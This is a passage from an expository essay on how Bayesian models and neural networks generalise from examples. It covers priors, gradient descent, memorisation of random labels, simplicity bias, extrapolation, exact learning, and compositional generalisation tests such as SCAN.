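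LeGris and colleagues applied the method to two openly available reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. These models also tended towards rules that were too simple or fitted only some of the examples. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B simplified more when it had less room to reason. The programs for its mistakes were 29% shorter than the variants that gave right answers at the lowest reasoning setting, and 19% shorter at the highest. People and machines had trouble with different puzzles. Their success rates correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34, whereas the machines' success rates correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. Similar mistakes therefore do not show that people and machines search for rules in the same way.

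### What a concept is worth when data are scarce

A good prior reduces the number of examples a learner needs, and Davies and Sankar calculate by how much in *The value of conceptual knowledge* (2026). Their example is a farmer who wants to know how well two fertilisers work but can run only one trial. He can learn nothing about one from a trial of the other if he thinks of them as unrelated, but if he knows that both work mainly by supplying nitrogen, he can apply them together in equal amounts and learn about both.

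Suppose his uncertainty about each effect has a variance of 1, and that chance variation in the harvest also has a variance of 1. Let ρ be the correlation that he expects between the two effects. The best single trial then reduces his average uncertainty by

(1 + ρ)² / (2(2 + ρ))

With no concept linking the fertilisers, ρ is 0 and the reduction is 0.25. If the concept of nitrogen links them and ρ is 0.9, the reduction is about 0.62, so he learns more than twice as much from the same field.

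If the farmer can design several trials, his advantage can grow at first, because he knows which questions to ask. It shrinks as trials accumulate and disappears with unlimited data. This is one reason why a system with a vast training set might do well without the concepts people need. But the result assumes that the data are about the same fertilisers the farmer will use, and that his belief about nitrogen is true. Davies and Sankar also mention a field experiment in Uganda, in which farmers who received concepts along with data made more profitable decisions than those who received only data.

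The farmer's concept enters the calculation only as a prior, a belief held before any trial about how the two effects go together. The player in the number game also uses statistics to reach the powers of two, by counting members, multiplying probabilities and averaging. Concept abstraction and statistical generalisation are therefore compatible. A Bayesian learner who grasps a rule from four examples differs from one who needs thousands in the hypotheses she considers and the priors she gives them.

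A neural network can learn such priors. Before it was adjusted to people's answers, the network that Lake and colleagues trained on the number game gave answers that had a correlation of 0.997 with the Bayesian model's on numbers from 1 to 100. Unlike the Bayesian model, it needed training on 100,000 artificial tasks, and it does not add up hypotheses one by one when it answers.

### Who chooses the hypotheses?

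A Bayesian model's predictions depend heavily on its hypotheses and priors, so it matters where they come from. In 2012 the psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued that Bayesian modellers have too much freedom in choosing them. A modeller can see that people choose the powers of two, add the powers of two to the hypothesis space with a high prior probability, and then conclude that people reason correctly by the standards of probability theory.

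Tenenbaum tried to avoid this by drawing on earlier analyses of how similar people find the digits 0 to 9. Those analyses had revealed groups of numbers with a shared mathematical property and runs of neighbouring numbers, and he extended both kinds of group to 100 by analogy. He still chose which mathematical properties to include, and he left their total prior probability and the preferred length of a run adjustable.

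Xu and Tenenbaum built the model's hypotheses from the adult participants' ratings of how similar the objects were. But the participants gave these ratings after learning the words, and were told to consider the same aspects of the objects that had guided their choices, so the ratings were not independent of the behaviour the model was meant to explain. The model also generalised too rarely from one Dalmatian to other dogs until the researchers added an adjustable preference for everyday categories such as "dog". It then fitted the adults' average answers almost perfectly.

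These choices make the close fit less impressive, but they can't explain the main result. The hypotheses and priors are the same whether people see one Dalmatian or three, so the narrowing has to come from the likelihood, and the size principle has no adjustable parameters. Changing a Bayesian model's priors doesn't always make it fit much better, either. When Lake and colleagues refitted the prior of every hypothesis in the number game to people's answers, the correlation on new sets rose only from 0.66 to 0.67. They had only 178 sets of examples for more than 5,000 priors, so a larger study might do better, but a theory that could fit anything would have passed this test.

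Another reply is to have a language model propose the hypotheses instead of the modeller. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) describes a model that does this, with each hypothesis stated in ordinary English. This allows a far wider range of rules than anyone could list. But the language model learned from text that people wrote, so its suggestions already reflect what people find natural. This makes the approach useful for predicting human judgements, but it does not explain why people find those rules natural.

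Learners may also have different hypotheses without behaving in obviously different ways. Xu and Tenenbaum allow that the children in their experiments may have lacked nested categories such as "Dalmatian", "dog" and "animal", and instead attached each new word to a narrower or broader range of things that look alike. A child who did this would pick out the other terriers by resemblance alone, and might leave out one with an unusual coat.

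## How a neural network learns from examples

Unlike a Bayesian model, which starts with a set of candidate rules, a neural network starts with a single function. This function usually gives useless answers at first, and training changes it little by little. How the designers arrange the network's calculations limits which functions it can become, and the examples and training procedure determine which of these it becomes.

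### Layers

A network calculates in stages called layers, each of which takes its numbers from the layer before. In *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) list the usual components. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and another adjustable number, and applies a fixed function to each total. A common choice is max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a function of this kind, a stack of layers would amount to one weighted sum.

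Suppose two inputs, u and v, are each either 0 or 1, and the network calculates

max(0, u − v) + max(0, v − u)

The first layer takes the two differences and replaces any negative one with zero, and the second layer adds the results. The output is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they match, which no single weighted sum of u and v can achieve. This network follows an exact rule, but a person chose its weights, which training would otherwise have to find.

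### Gradient descent

The smallest possible network has a single weight, w, and computes y = wx. Suppose it has one training example, in which x is 1 and the right answer is 2. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Here it is the squared error, (wx − 2)². If w starts at 0, the output is 0 and the loss is 4.

The gradient is the slope of the loss, or how fast the loss changes as the weight increases. In this case the slope is 2(wx − 2)x, which equals −4 when w is 0. The minus sign means that increasing w will reduce the loss. Gradient descent moves the weight in the direction that reduces the loss, by an amount that depends on a chosen step size. With a step size of 0.1,

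new w = 0 − 0.1 × (−4) = 0.4

At the next update, the slope is −3.2 and w becomes 0.72. The update after that brings w to 0.976. Each update removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 2, so after 20 updates w is about 1.98. If the step size were 1, w would jump from 0 to 4, then back to 0, and so on forever.

A real network has a slope for every weight, and the training program calculates these slopes by working backwards through the layers. The loss is an average over many examples, so to save time the program usually estimates the slopes from a small random batch at each update. This is called stochastic gradient descent. Developers also use refinements such as Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight separately. None of these methods is sure to reach the lowest possible loss, because following the slope downhill can end in a dip that isn't the lowest one.

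Training adjusts the network's weights in whatever direction reduces the error in its outputs. Even when the examples are pictures of triangles, the procedure includes no instructions about sides or corners.

### Training without labels

Image classifiers learn by fitting labelled examples, but this describes only part of how developers train a language model. In the first and longest stage, text written by people supplies the answers, so nobody has to label it. If the text reads "A triangle has three sides" and the model, given the first four words, assigns "sides" a probability p, the loss is −ln p. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the loss from 2.30 to 0.69.

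Developers often then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and receives scores for them. Suppose it attempts a maths problem eight times, and a checking program finds that two of the answers are right. Training then makes the pieces of text in those two attempts more probable and those in the other six less probable. Gradient descent still changes the weights, but no example shows the model what it should have written. Because the model generates the attempts, the data change as it learns. Reasoning models get an important part of their training this way, so what they learn depends on which attempts they happened to make and how those scored, as well as on the text that people wrote.

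### What a smooth mapping can do

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argued in the 2017 Keras Blog post *The limitations of deep learning* that a network can only transform its inputs smoothly and continuously, because gradient descent needs slopes. A network treats each input as a point in space, so a photograph described by 3,072 numbers is a point with 3,072 coordinates. Each layer moves the points in a simple way, and together the layers perform one complicated transformation. Chollet compares this to uncrumpling a ball of paper by a series of small movements.

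François Chollet concluded that networks can generalise only "locally", to inputs very close to their training data, whereas people can deal with situations unlike any they have met. He also predicted that no amount of data would enable a network to read a description of a software product and write the code. That prediction was wrong, because language models now write working software from descriptions. In a later edition of his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, he keeps his claim about local generalisation. He describes a language model as a curve fitted to data that stores millions of small text-processing programs and retrieves them when a prompt resembles something in its training.

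Smoothness implies less than this argument needs. It guarantees that a small enough change in the input makes only a small change in the output, but it doesn't say how small is small enough. The function

1 / (1 + e^(−1000(x − 0.5)))

is smooth everywhere, yet it rises from 0.007 to 0.993 as x goes from 0.495 to 0.505. Chollet himself describes how a tiny, carefully calculated change to a photograph of a panda can make a network label it a gibbon.

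A smooth network can also follow an exact rule when its inputs take separate values, as letters and digits do. The network that compares u and v is continuous, and it is exactly right for all four pairs of inputs. Smoothness is a restriction only when the inputs vary continuously, because a continuous function must pass through the values between 0 and 1 and can't jump from one to the other at exactly 0.5. When a language model writes a paragraph, the program picks one piece of text at a time, so the whole process isn't a single smooth mapping, and a tiny difference in probability can change a word and everything that follows.

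Smoothness also doesn't determine what happens away from the data. A straight line and a cubic can both pass through (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and both are smooth, but they give different values at x = 3. Chollet's better argument is that the chain of transformations is static, so one pass through a network performs a fixed number of steps, however many the problem requires. But this limit applies to a single pass, and a reasoning model makes many passes before it answers.

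### Networks that memorised random labels

A network could reach a low loss by learning what birds look like or by memorising which training photographs have the label "bird". Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how easily it can do the second. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as birds, cats and trucks. They trained a network with about 1.65 million weights on 50,000 of the photographs, then trained the same design again after replacing every label with a random one. Without any of the usual aids to generalisation, the results were:

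| Labels used in training | Right on training images | Right on new images |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

Guessing would get 10% right. The random labels had no pattern to learn, so the second network could only have memorised them, and it took only slightly longer to train than the first. Networks with other designs gave similar results. On a larger collection of about a million images in 1,000 categories, a network learned 95.2% of the random labels.

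*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why this was so puzzling. Suppose someone judges mangoes by colour and softness and plots each one as a point on a square. If one straight line separates a thousand good mangoes from the bad ones, that is unlikely to be luck, because no straight line could separate them under most other labellings. Statistical learning theory makes this precise. If a learner chooses from an inflexible enough set of rules, its error on the training data will probably be close to its error on new data. But the networks in the experiment could fit any labels at all, so fitting the true ones perfectly was no sign that they would do well on new photographs. The theory could not explain why the first network was right so often, though this did not refute it, because it gives no guarantee for such flexible learners.

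Standard aids, such as training on randomly cropped copies of the images, raised the score on new images only from about 86% to 89%, so they were not the main reason either. The two networks in the table had the same design, training procedure and fit to the training data. But the true labels followed a pattern, and something led the first network to learn it when it could have memorised 50,000 separate answers.

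### A preference for simple functions

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a preference for simple functions explains this, and that neural networks are not unusual in having one. He recommends a "soft inductive bias", where the learner can represent almost any function but favours the simple ones among those that fit the data.

His main example is a polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of x. One such penalty squares each coefficient, multiplies the square by 10 for x, 100 for x² and 1,000 for x³, and adds the results. For the three points above, the line y = x has a penalty of 10. The cubic, which multiplies out to 3x − 3x² + x³, has a penalty of 90 + 900 + 1,000, or 1,990. The lowest-penalty cubic through all three points is nearly straight and predicts 2.94 at x = 3. If a fourth observation turned out to be (3, 9), the learner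 could still bend its curve to fit, but a learner restricted to straight lines could not.

Wilson shows that a polynomial with powers up to x¹⁵⁰ and a penalty of this kind can fit simple data sensibly and pure noise exactly. When some of the CIFAR-10 labels are wrong, a Gaussian process, an older statistical method, behaves much as the networks did. He concludes that if neural networks need a new theory of generalisation, the polynomial does too.

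A neural network can have a preference for simple functions without any explicit penalty. Evidence from GPT-3 and from untrained models suggests that much of this preference exists before training. Wilson argues that simple functions tend to tolerate small changes in the weights, so many more settings of the weights produce them than produce complex ones, especially in large networks. He cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fit its training data. These networks generalised about as well as ones trained by gradient descent, which suggests that gradient descent is not the main source of the preference. He still considers it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger preference.

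The same idea helps explain double descent. As researchers make a network larger, its error on new data often falls, then rises, then falls again. The error peaks near the size at which the network can barely fit all the training data, where few of its possible functions do so. A larger network can fit the data in many ways, some of them simpler.

Wilson also points to a theorem that links simplicity to generalisation. Let n be the number of training examples, b the length in bits of the network's description in some code fixed beforehand, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. Then, leaving out a small correction,

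error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

If a network fits 50,000 examples perfectly and its description takes 5,000 bits, then with 95% confidence its error on new cases is at most about 19%. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes needs roughly 166,000 bits just to record them. The same formula puts that network's maximum error above 100%, which guarantees nothing. The formula therefore separates learning from memorising, which the older measures of flexibility failed to do. Wilson reports that a bound of this type put the error of one real CIFAR-10 network, with millions of weights, at no more than 16.6%. The guarantee covers only new cases from the same source as the training data.

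Sterkenburg and colleagues think that explaining networks' success by a bias towards simple functions assumes that simple functions are the right ones for the task. In the older theory, simplicity was a property of the whole set of rules available to the learner, and a theorem connected it to generalisation without assuming that the world is simple. In the newer explanations, simplicity is a property of a single function and depends on the code used to describe it, as with "green" and "grue". The bounds that Wilson uses are informative only if some function with a short description fits the data.

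The formula holds for any code fixed in advance, so a short network that fits 50,000 photographs comes with a guarantee about more photographs of the same sort. But the formula doesn't explain why a short network can fit photographs. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider whether people partly create the simple patterns by how they collect and organise data. For example, a collection in which every picture belongs to one of ten familiar classes is already much more orderly than the world.

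### Comparing new cases with old ones

A trained network's behaviour can also be explained through its training examples. Domingos (2020) proved in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* that the network's output can be written as a weighted comparison between the new input and every training example. This is approximately how a kernel machine works, an older kind of program that stores examples and predicts by measuring how similar a new input is to each one.

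In the one-weight network, w is 0.4 after one update, so the prediction for x = 3 is 1.2. Increasing w by one unit changes the output by 1 at the training example, where x is 1, and by 3 at the new input. The product of these changes, 3, measures how much learning about one input affects the output for the other. Multiplying it by the step size, 0.1, and by 4, which is how strongly the error at the example pushes the output upwards, also gives 1.2. The prediction is therefore the network's starting output, 0, plus a contribution from the training example.

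With many examples and many updates, the formula becomes

output for x = starting output + a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the training examples. For two inputs, K measures how far changes to the weights that affect the network's output for one also affect its output for the other, summed over the whole of training. Each a depends on how wrong the network was about that example during training. Domingos concludes that networks in effect memorise their data and match new cases against it, which sounds very like an exemplar model. He thinks this explains why they can fail badly on inputs far from any training example, and doubts that they discover new ways of representing things.

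The theorem does not support all of this. In an ordinary kernel machine the numbers a₁, a₂, … are fixed after training, but in Domingos's formula they change with the new input, as he acknowledges, so a trained network is less like a kernel machine than the formula makes it look. His proof also assumes infinitely small training steps. Courtois and colleagues extended it to steps of ordinary size, with an error that depends on the squares of the step sizes, but they could not derive a version for the Adam optimiser.

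A larger difficulty is that K need not measure resemblance in any ordinary sense. In the one-weight network, K is proportional to the product of the two inputs, so K is a thousand times larger for 1 and 1,000 than for 1 and 1. This network compares new inputs with a single example, yet once w reaches 2 it doubles every number correctly. A network that works by weighted comparison with examples can therefore still follow a rule far away from them.

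In a less trivial case, Courtois and colleagues gave a network rows of 64 cells with two marked, and trained it to report whether the middle of the row lay between the marks. There are 2,016 possible rows, so after training on 1,024 examples they could test every one, and the network got them all right. They used plain gradient descent, the method closest to the theorem. In another experiment, some designs learned to fill in the gaps between pairs of marks and still worked on rows with twice as many marks as in training, but a slight change to the design prevented this. The team concludes that a network learns only from similarity and is never guaranteed to extrapolate. Their experiments support the second claim, but the first means little if similarity can be whatever an exact rule requires.

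Wilson accepts that networks use similarity but stresses that they learn which similarity to use. Two photographs of faces turned to the same angle may differ in almost every pixel. A method that compares pixels can estimate an angle of 60 degrees if it has plenty of examples at 59 and 61. But a network trained to report the angle can come to represent faces at similar angles by similar patterns of numbers, and so recognise 60 degrees after seeing only distant angles. In exemplar models, the attention weights determine which similarities matter. In a network, gradient descent can adjust what counts as similar, but only in ways that reduce the loss on the training examples.

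### Inside or outside the data

People who doubt neural networks often say that they only interpolate. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) distinguishes two meanings of the word in this field. A function interpolates its training data if it fits every example exactly, as Zhang's networks did. A prediction is an interpolation if the new case lies within the region that the examples cover. A function that fits its data exactly can still make predictions outside that region.

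*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines the region as the convex hull of the data. On a flat surface, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. In general, a case is inside the hull if it is a weighted average of training examples, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. It is outside if, in at least one direction, it lies further out than every example.

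A space with many dimensions has a great many directions, so nearly every new point is further out in at least one of them. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a theorem from 1988 says that, when d is large, a new point will probably be inside the hull only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d examples. For 100 dimensions that is about 11 trillion, and a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072. The result is not just a quirk of pixels. Balestriero and colleagues also took the 512 numbers that a trained network produces inside itself for each image, picked some of them at random, and counted how many new images fell inside the hull:

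| Image collection | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

They conclude that all current image models extrapolate almost all the time. Since these models often predict accurately, being outside the convex hull of the training data can't be a reliable sign that a prediction will be wrong.

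Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that the convex hull is taken in the wrong space. Data with many coordinates may vary in only a few ways, like points along a curve. Suppose two training examples lie at the ends of a quarter circle, at 0 and 90 degrees. A new case at 45 degrees is halfway between them along the curve, so predicting it is interpolation if position is measured by angle. But the convex hull of the two examples is the straight line joining them, and the new case isn't on that line, so by the hull definition predicting it is extrapolation.

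Bonnasse-Gahot looked for the few ways in which real data vary, using networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. He trained a second network to compress the 128 numbers in the last layer before the answer into a handful, then rebuild them. Four or eight numbers were enough for the original network to classify almost as accurately from the rebuilt version. In this smaller space most new images were inside the hull, and the more accurate networks needed fewer dimensions. He also found that closeness to the training examples predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did.

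Balestriero and colleagues warned that reducing dimensions can make points look surrounded when they are not. They showed this by flattening the corners of a many-dimensional cube, none of which is inside the hull of the others. Bonnasse-Gahot's check on accuracy partly answers them by showing that the numbers he kept are the ones that matter for the network's answers. But those numbers leave out whatever the network ignores. *Deep Learning with Python* describes an image model that labels a leopard-print sofa a leopard. Inside such a network, the sofa may well be close to the training leopards, so measuring closeness there would not reveal the mistake.

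The convex hull is useful when there are few inputs. If a model predicts drug doses from age and weight, and its training data include no one over 60, the hull shows that a 75-year-old patient is a new kind of case. With photographs, an ordinary new picture of a cat and an X-ray of a knee both fall outside the hull, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Closeness in the smaller space can be used to rank new photographs by how likely the network is to be right about them, at least when they come from the same source as the training data. But this closeness depends on what that particular network has learned to treat as alike, so it is less useful for checking whether the network has learned the right thing.

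Neither measure shows which rule a network has learned. When Zhang's team randomised the labels, the pixel distances between the new photographs and the training photographs did not change, but the network did no better than chance on the new ones. The network y = 2x gives the right output for an input of 1,000, although it was trained only on an input of 1.

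## Applying a rule beyond the training data

A person who understands the instruction "copy this number" can copy any number, including ones unlike those she practised on. A network can also apply a simple rule far from its examples, but only if gradient descent on those examples sets the relevant weights correctly. In 1998 the American psychologist Gary Marcus described a task in which gradient descent never sets those weights correctly.

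### Copying numbers that end in zero

*Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) describes Marcus's task, in which a network receives the five binary digits of a whole number from 0 to 31 and should output the same digits. The network trains only on even numbers, whose last binary digit is always 0, and is tested only on odd numbers, whose last digit is always 1. For example, it may train on 10110 (22) but never on 10111 (23). According to *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021), Marcus reported that people typically copy the odd numbers easily. Feedforward networks, in which numbers pass through the layers once from input to output, usually fail.

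The failure follows from how gradient descent works. In the simplest such network, the last output is a weighted sum of the five inputs plus an adjustable constant:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅ + b

If the correct digit is t, the squared error is (y − t)², and its slope with respect to w₅ is 2(y − t)x₅. Since x₅ is 0 in every training example, this slope is always 0, and w₅ never moves from its starting value. The correct last digit in training is also always 0, so training pushes the other four weights and b towards 0. If w₅ starts at 0.1, the trained network will give about 0.1 as the last digit of every odd number, instead of 1. Extra layers don't help, because the slope for any weight attached to the last input still contains the factor x₅.

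The network learns to copy the first four digits, but each output has its own weights, so what it learns about those digits doesn't carry over to the fifth. The training data doesn't show which rule is right either, because "copy all five digits" and "copy the first four and write 0" both fit all 16 even numbers. People prefer the first rule partly because they see two rows of digits and assume that the positions correspond. The network has no information about which positions correspond, and it would learn equally well if someone scrambled the order of its inputs before training. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* argues that people find this task easy because the copying rule stands out to them, and that other tasks lack the correspondences that make it stand out. A person who had to answer by pressing five unlabelled buttons, one of which had never been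 correct, would have to guess what that button was for.

Designers can build in the missing assumption, though in each example here they already knew what the network was supposed to learn. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position, so whatever it learns from the first four digits also applies to the fifth, and it can copy numbers of any length. Another solution in *Extrapolation in NLP* converts the digits into a single quantity, which turns copying into the straight line y = x. A third represents the digit 0 by the number 1 and the digit 1 by the number 0. The last input is then always 1 during training, so its weight can change, but this fails if more than one digit stays constant.

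### Straight lines outside the data

Marcus's network fails on a feature that never varies in training. Many networks also go wrong when a familiar quantity is larger than it was in training. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the predictions of feedforward networks using the function max(0, x) soon follow straight lines outside the training data.

A small network shows why. The function

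max(0, x) + 2 max(0, x − 1) + 2 max(0, x − 2)

equals x² when x is 0, 1, 2 or 3. Each term adds a bend, at 0, 1 and 2, and the bends let the function follow the curve. There are no bends after 2, so from there on the function is a straight line with a slope of 5. At x = 10 it gives 44, and the right answer is 100.

Any network of this type computes a function with a limited number of bends, so its graph must eventually become straight. Xu and colleagues showed that gradient descent tends to produce functions that become straight almost as soon as inputs fall outside the range of the training data. Their proof covers networks with two layers, squared error, unlimited width and infinitely small training steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line still accounted for more than 99% of the variation in predictions along any direction outward from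 zero. These networks therefore failed to extrapolate squares, square roots and cosines.

They can extrapolate a straight-line rule, but only if the training data vary in every direction. The error was much larger when the researchers kept one input constant or allowed some inputs to take only positive values. Copying binary digits is a straight-line rule, but Marcus's training set has both defects.

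A network can apply a rule that isn't a straight line beyond its training data if its designers build the right kind of curve or choice into it. For example, to find the shortest distance to a town, a network can add the shortest distance to each neighbouring town to the length of the connecting road, then choose the smallest total. Addition is a straight-line operation, but choosing the smallest total is not. If that choice is already part of the network's design, the network only has to learn the addition. Xu and colleagues found that networks designed this way could handle larger maps and longer roads than those in training, but they note that this depends on knowing the problem well or searching extensively for a suitable design.

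These results don't apply directly to a language model doing arithmetic. A model that adds two long numbers digit by digit never needs to extend a curve, because every step involves digits it has seen many times. It can still fail, because it has to repeat a familiar step more times than it did in training.

### Right on average and right every time

Ordinary training aims for a low average error on cases from the training distribution. In *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025), György, Lattimore and colleagues argue that this is the wrong aim for systems that have to reason. They recommend exact learning (a term from Dana Angluin's 1988 work), which requires a correct answer to every well-formed input. By this standard, a system that makes one error in a million cases has failed, even though its statistical performance is excellent.

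The two standards can differ greatly even for a very simple rule. Suppose a learner sees pairs of 20-digit binary numbers, each pair labelled "yes" or "no", and has to work out the rule. The rule might be "the left number is at least as large as the right one" or "the left number is larger". Both are linear classifiers, which add up the inputs with fixed weights and output "yes" if the total passes a threshold. Here the weights are the place values of the digits, positive for the left number and negative for the right. The two rules differ only in whether a total of exactly 0 counts as "yes", so they disagree only when the numbers are equal.

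If the pairs are random, two 20-digit binary numbers are equal about once in 1,048,576 pairs. A learner that picks the wrong rule will therefore almost never make a mistake, and a test with 10,000 random pairs has only about a 1% chance of including an equal pair. But the learner can't reliably identify the correct rule until it has seen an equal pair.

György and colleagues derive a lower bound from this. Let p be the probability that a random example distinguishes two possible rules. With fewer than 1/(2p) examples, any learner will fail to identify the correct rule at least a quarter of the time, for at least one of the two rules. This is because the chance that n examples include one that distinguishes the rules is at most np, which is less than a half. So more than half the time, the data look the same under either rule. The learner then gives the same answer whichever rule is correct,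 and that answer can be right for only one of them. In the example, 1/(2p) is 524,288. Each extra digit in the two numbers doubles it, so for 50-digit numbers it is more than 500 trillion.

The bound assumes that the examples are drawn independently at random and that the learner must work whichever rule is correct. A learner that always used the rule "at least as large" would need no examples if that rule were correct. György and colleagues therefore use symmetry to prove a second result about particular learners and rules. An ordinary feedforward network has no built-in bias between "yes" and "no", or between one input position and another. Swapping the left and right numbers and also swapping "yes" and "no" turns the rule "at least as large" into "larger". A network for which neither swap makes a difference favours neither rule, so the same lower bound applies to it. The distribution of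 examples must have the same symmetry, as it does when every pair is equally likely.

A similar result holds for transformers, the design behind most language models, in which each position in a text can use information from other positions. A transformer treats positions differently, but before training it treats all symbols alike. Swapping 0 with 1 and "yes" with "no" throughout again turns one rule into the other.

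The first bound also applies to people. Someone who had to infer the rule from random pairs of 20-digit numbers would have the same difficulty. People usually learn such rules because somebody tells them what to do with a tie, or because they think of that case and ask. The result therefore shows how little a learner can infer from random examples, and is not evidence of a defect specific to neural networks.

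### Teaching the steps

A teacher who knows the rule can choose better examples. György and colleagues prove that one standard method, which places the boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side, can learn any linear classifier on d binary digits from at most 2d + 2 well-chosen examples. For two 20-digit binary numbers, that is 82 examples instead of half a million. György and colleagues expect a neural network to do poorly with so few, because its symmetries allow too many other rules to fit the same examples.

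Training can also make a model less exact. György and colleagues cite a demonstration by Guy Van den Broeck in which a transformer started with weights that solved a logical task perfectly, but ordinary next-word training on examples of the same task could leave it unable to do so.

*Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (2025) studies training examples that act as templates for the small steps of a calculation. A network needs only 2ℓ templates to learn to add two binary numbers of ℓ digits, and 11ℓ to learn to multiply them. For 20-digit addition, that is 40 templates, compared with about a trillion possible pairs of numbers. Neural networks can therefore learn a procedure exactly, at least when people have already divided it into steps.

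György and colleagues tested a version of this idea on logic problems. Given rules such as "if frail then grumpy" and facts such as "frail", a transformer had to determine whether "grumpy" follows. An earlier study had generated such problems in two ways and found that near-perfect accuracy on one kind did not carry over to the other. György and colleagues trained their model on one kind and had it write down each new fact before answering, which reduced the task to one small step at a time. The model scored 1.0 on that kind and 0.999 on the other.

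Existing methods keep improving, which is the strongest reason to doubt that researchers need a new aim. György and colleagues acknowledge that newer models often avoid the failures reported in older ones, and that further training might remove the remaining mistakes for most practical purposes. They reply that even unlikely mistakes become unacceptable when systems act with less supervision and an error could be catastrophic. This reply is convincing for some uses, but it doesn't establish their title's claim that exactness is necessary for general intelligence, because people reason well enough to do science despite making frequent mistakes.

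Exactness is also hard to check. A system that compares two 20-digit binary numbers has about a trillion possible inputs, and the number of possible questions in ordinary language is unlimited. György and colleagues answer that exactness can guide research as a goal even when nobody can confirm that a system has reached it, and they suggest formal proofs about networks and deliberate searches for failures.

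Others propose leaving the exact part to conventional software. A program that checks mathematical proofs can reject every invalid step that a network suggests, so the network's mistakes waste time but don't produce false results. But when a question is in ordinary words, something has to translate it into the program's language first. György and colleagues cite a learned translator for mathematics that was correct on 76% of problems like those in its training and 46% of others. A valid proof of a mistranslated statement doesn't answer the original question, so this approach moves the difficulty to the translation, where it may be smaller.

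### The argument from systematicity

The rules in these examples apply to numbers, but rules for combining words raise the same question. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn focused on such rules in a famous 1988 argument against neural networks.

Fodor and Pylyshyn based their argument on the systematicity of human thought, meaning that the ability to think one thing comes with the ability to think related things. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A symbolic system easily explains this because it has separate symbols for dogs, cats and chasing, and a rule that allows either noun in either place, so a system that can build the first sentence can also build the second. Nothing in the design of a neural network creates this link, so training might give a network both abilities or only one. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded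 that networks are poor models of the mind unless they merely implement a symbolic system, as a computer's circuits implement its software.

They had a similar complaint about learning. In a passage quoted in *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026), they said that connectionism, the study of minds as neural networks, treats learning as "basically a sort of statistical modeling". They contrasted this with forming hypotheses and testing them against evidence. A Bayesian learner does both, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks.

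*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes two common replies to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Some critics said specialised networks could be more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed, while others said people are less systematic than the two had claimed. For a long time neither side had a standard test.

### Learning to jump

Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced SCAN in *Generalization without Systematicity* as a test of compositional generalisation, which means handling new combinations of parts that the learner already knows. SCAN consists of 20,910 commands made from 13 words, each paired with the correct sequence of actions. "Jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and "jump around right" means repeating a right turn followed by a jump four times.

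The networks were recurrent: they read a command one word at a time and carried forward a set of numbers that represented it so far. Lake and Baroni tried 180 designs on several ways of dividing the commands between training and test. The best average scores were:

| Commands in the test | Correct |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need longer action sequences than any in training | 20.8% |
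| Combinations with "turn left", which appeared in training only by itself | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", which appeared in training only by itself | 1.2% |

In the last test, the networks had learned "run twice", "walk twice" and many other combinations, and had seen "jump" by itself thousands of times, but they still could not produce the actions for "jump twice". The networks saw the action for turning left in many contexts, because it is also part of the answer to other commands, such as "walk left". They saw the action JUMP only as the answer to one command. It never appeared in a longer answer, just as a final 1 never appeared in Marcus's even numbers, and training may well have taught the networks that it did not belong there.

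Even the good score for "turn left" did not come from applying the rule a person would use. One network could follow "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". It made 45 errors, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else.

Lake and Baroni acknowledged that training on "jump" only in isolation gave the networks little evidence that it combines with other words in the same way as "walk", so they added some combinations containing "jump" to the training data. With 8 of these, the best network got 38.3% of the remaining combinations right. With 16 it reached 77.8%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. The networks did generalise, but gradually, whereas a learner with the rule would have needed one or two examples.

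The same weakness appeared in a small translation experiment. After seeing "I am daxy" and its French equivalent 1,000 times, a network correctly translated only one of eight simple variations such as "you are daxy". It got all eight right with "tired", which it had seen in 80 different constructions.

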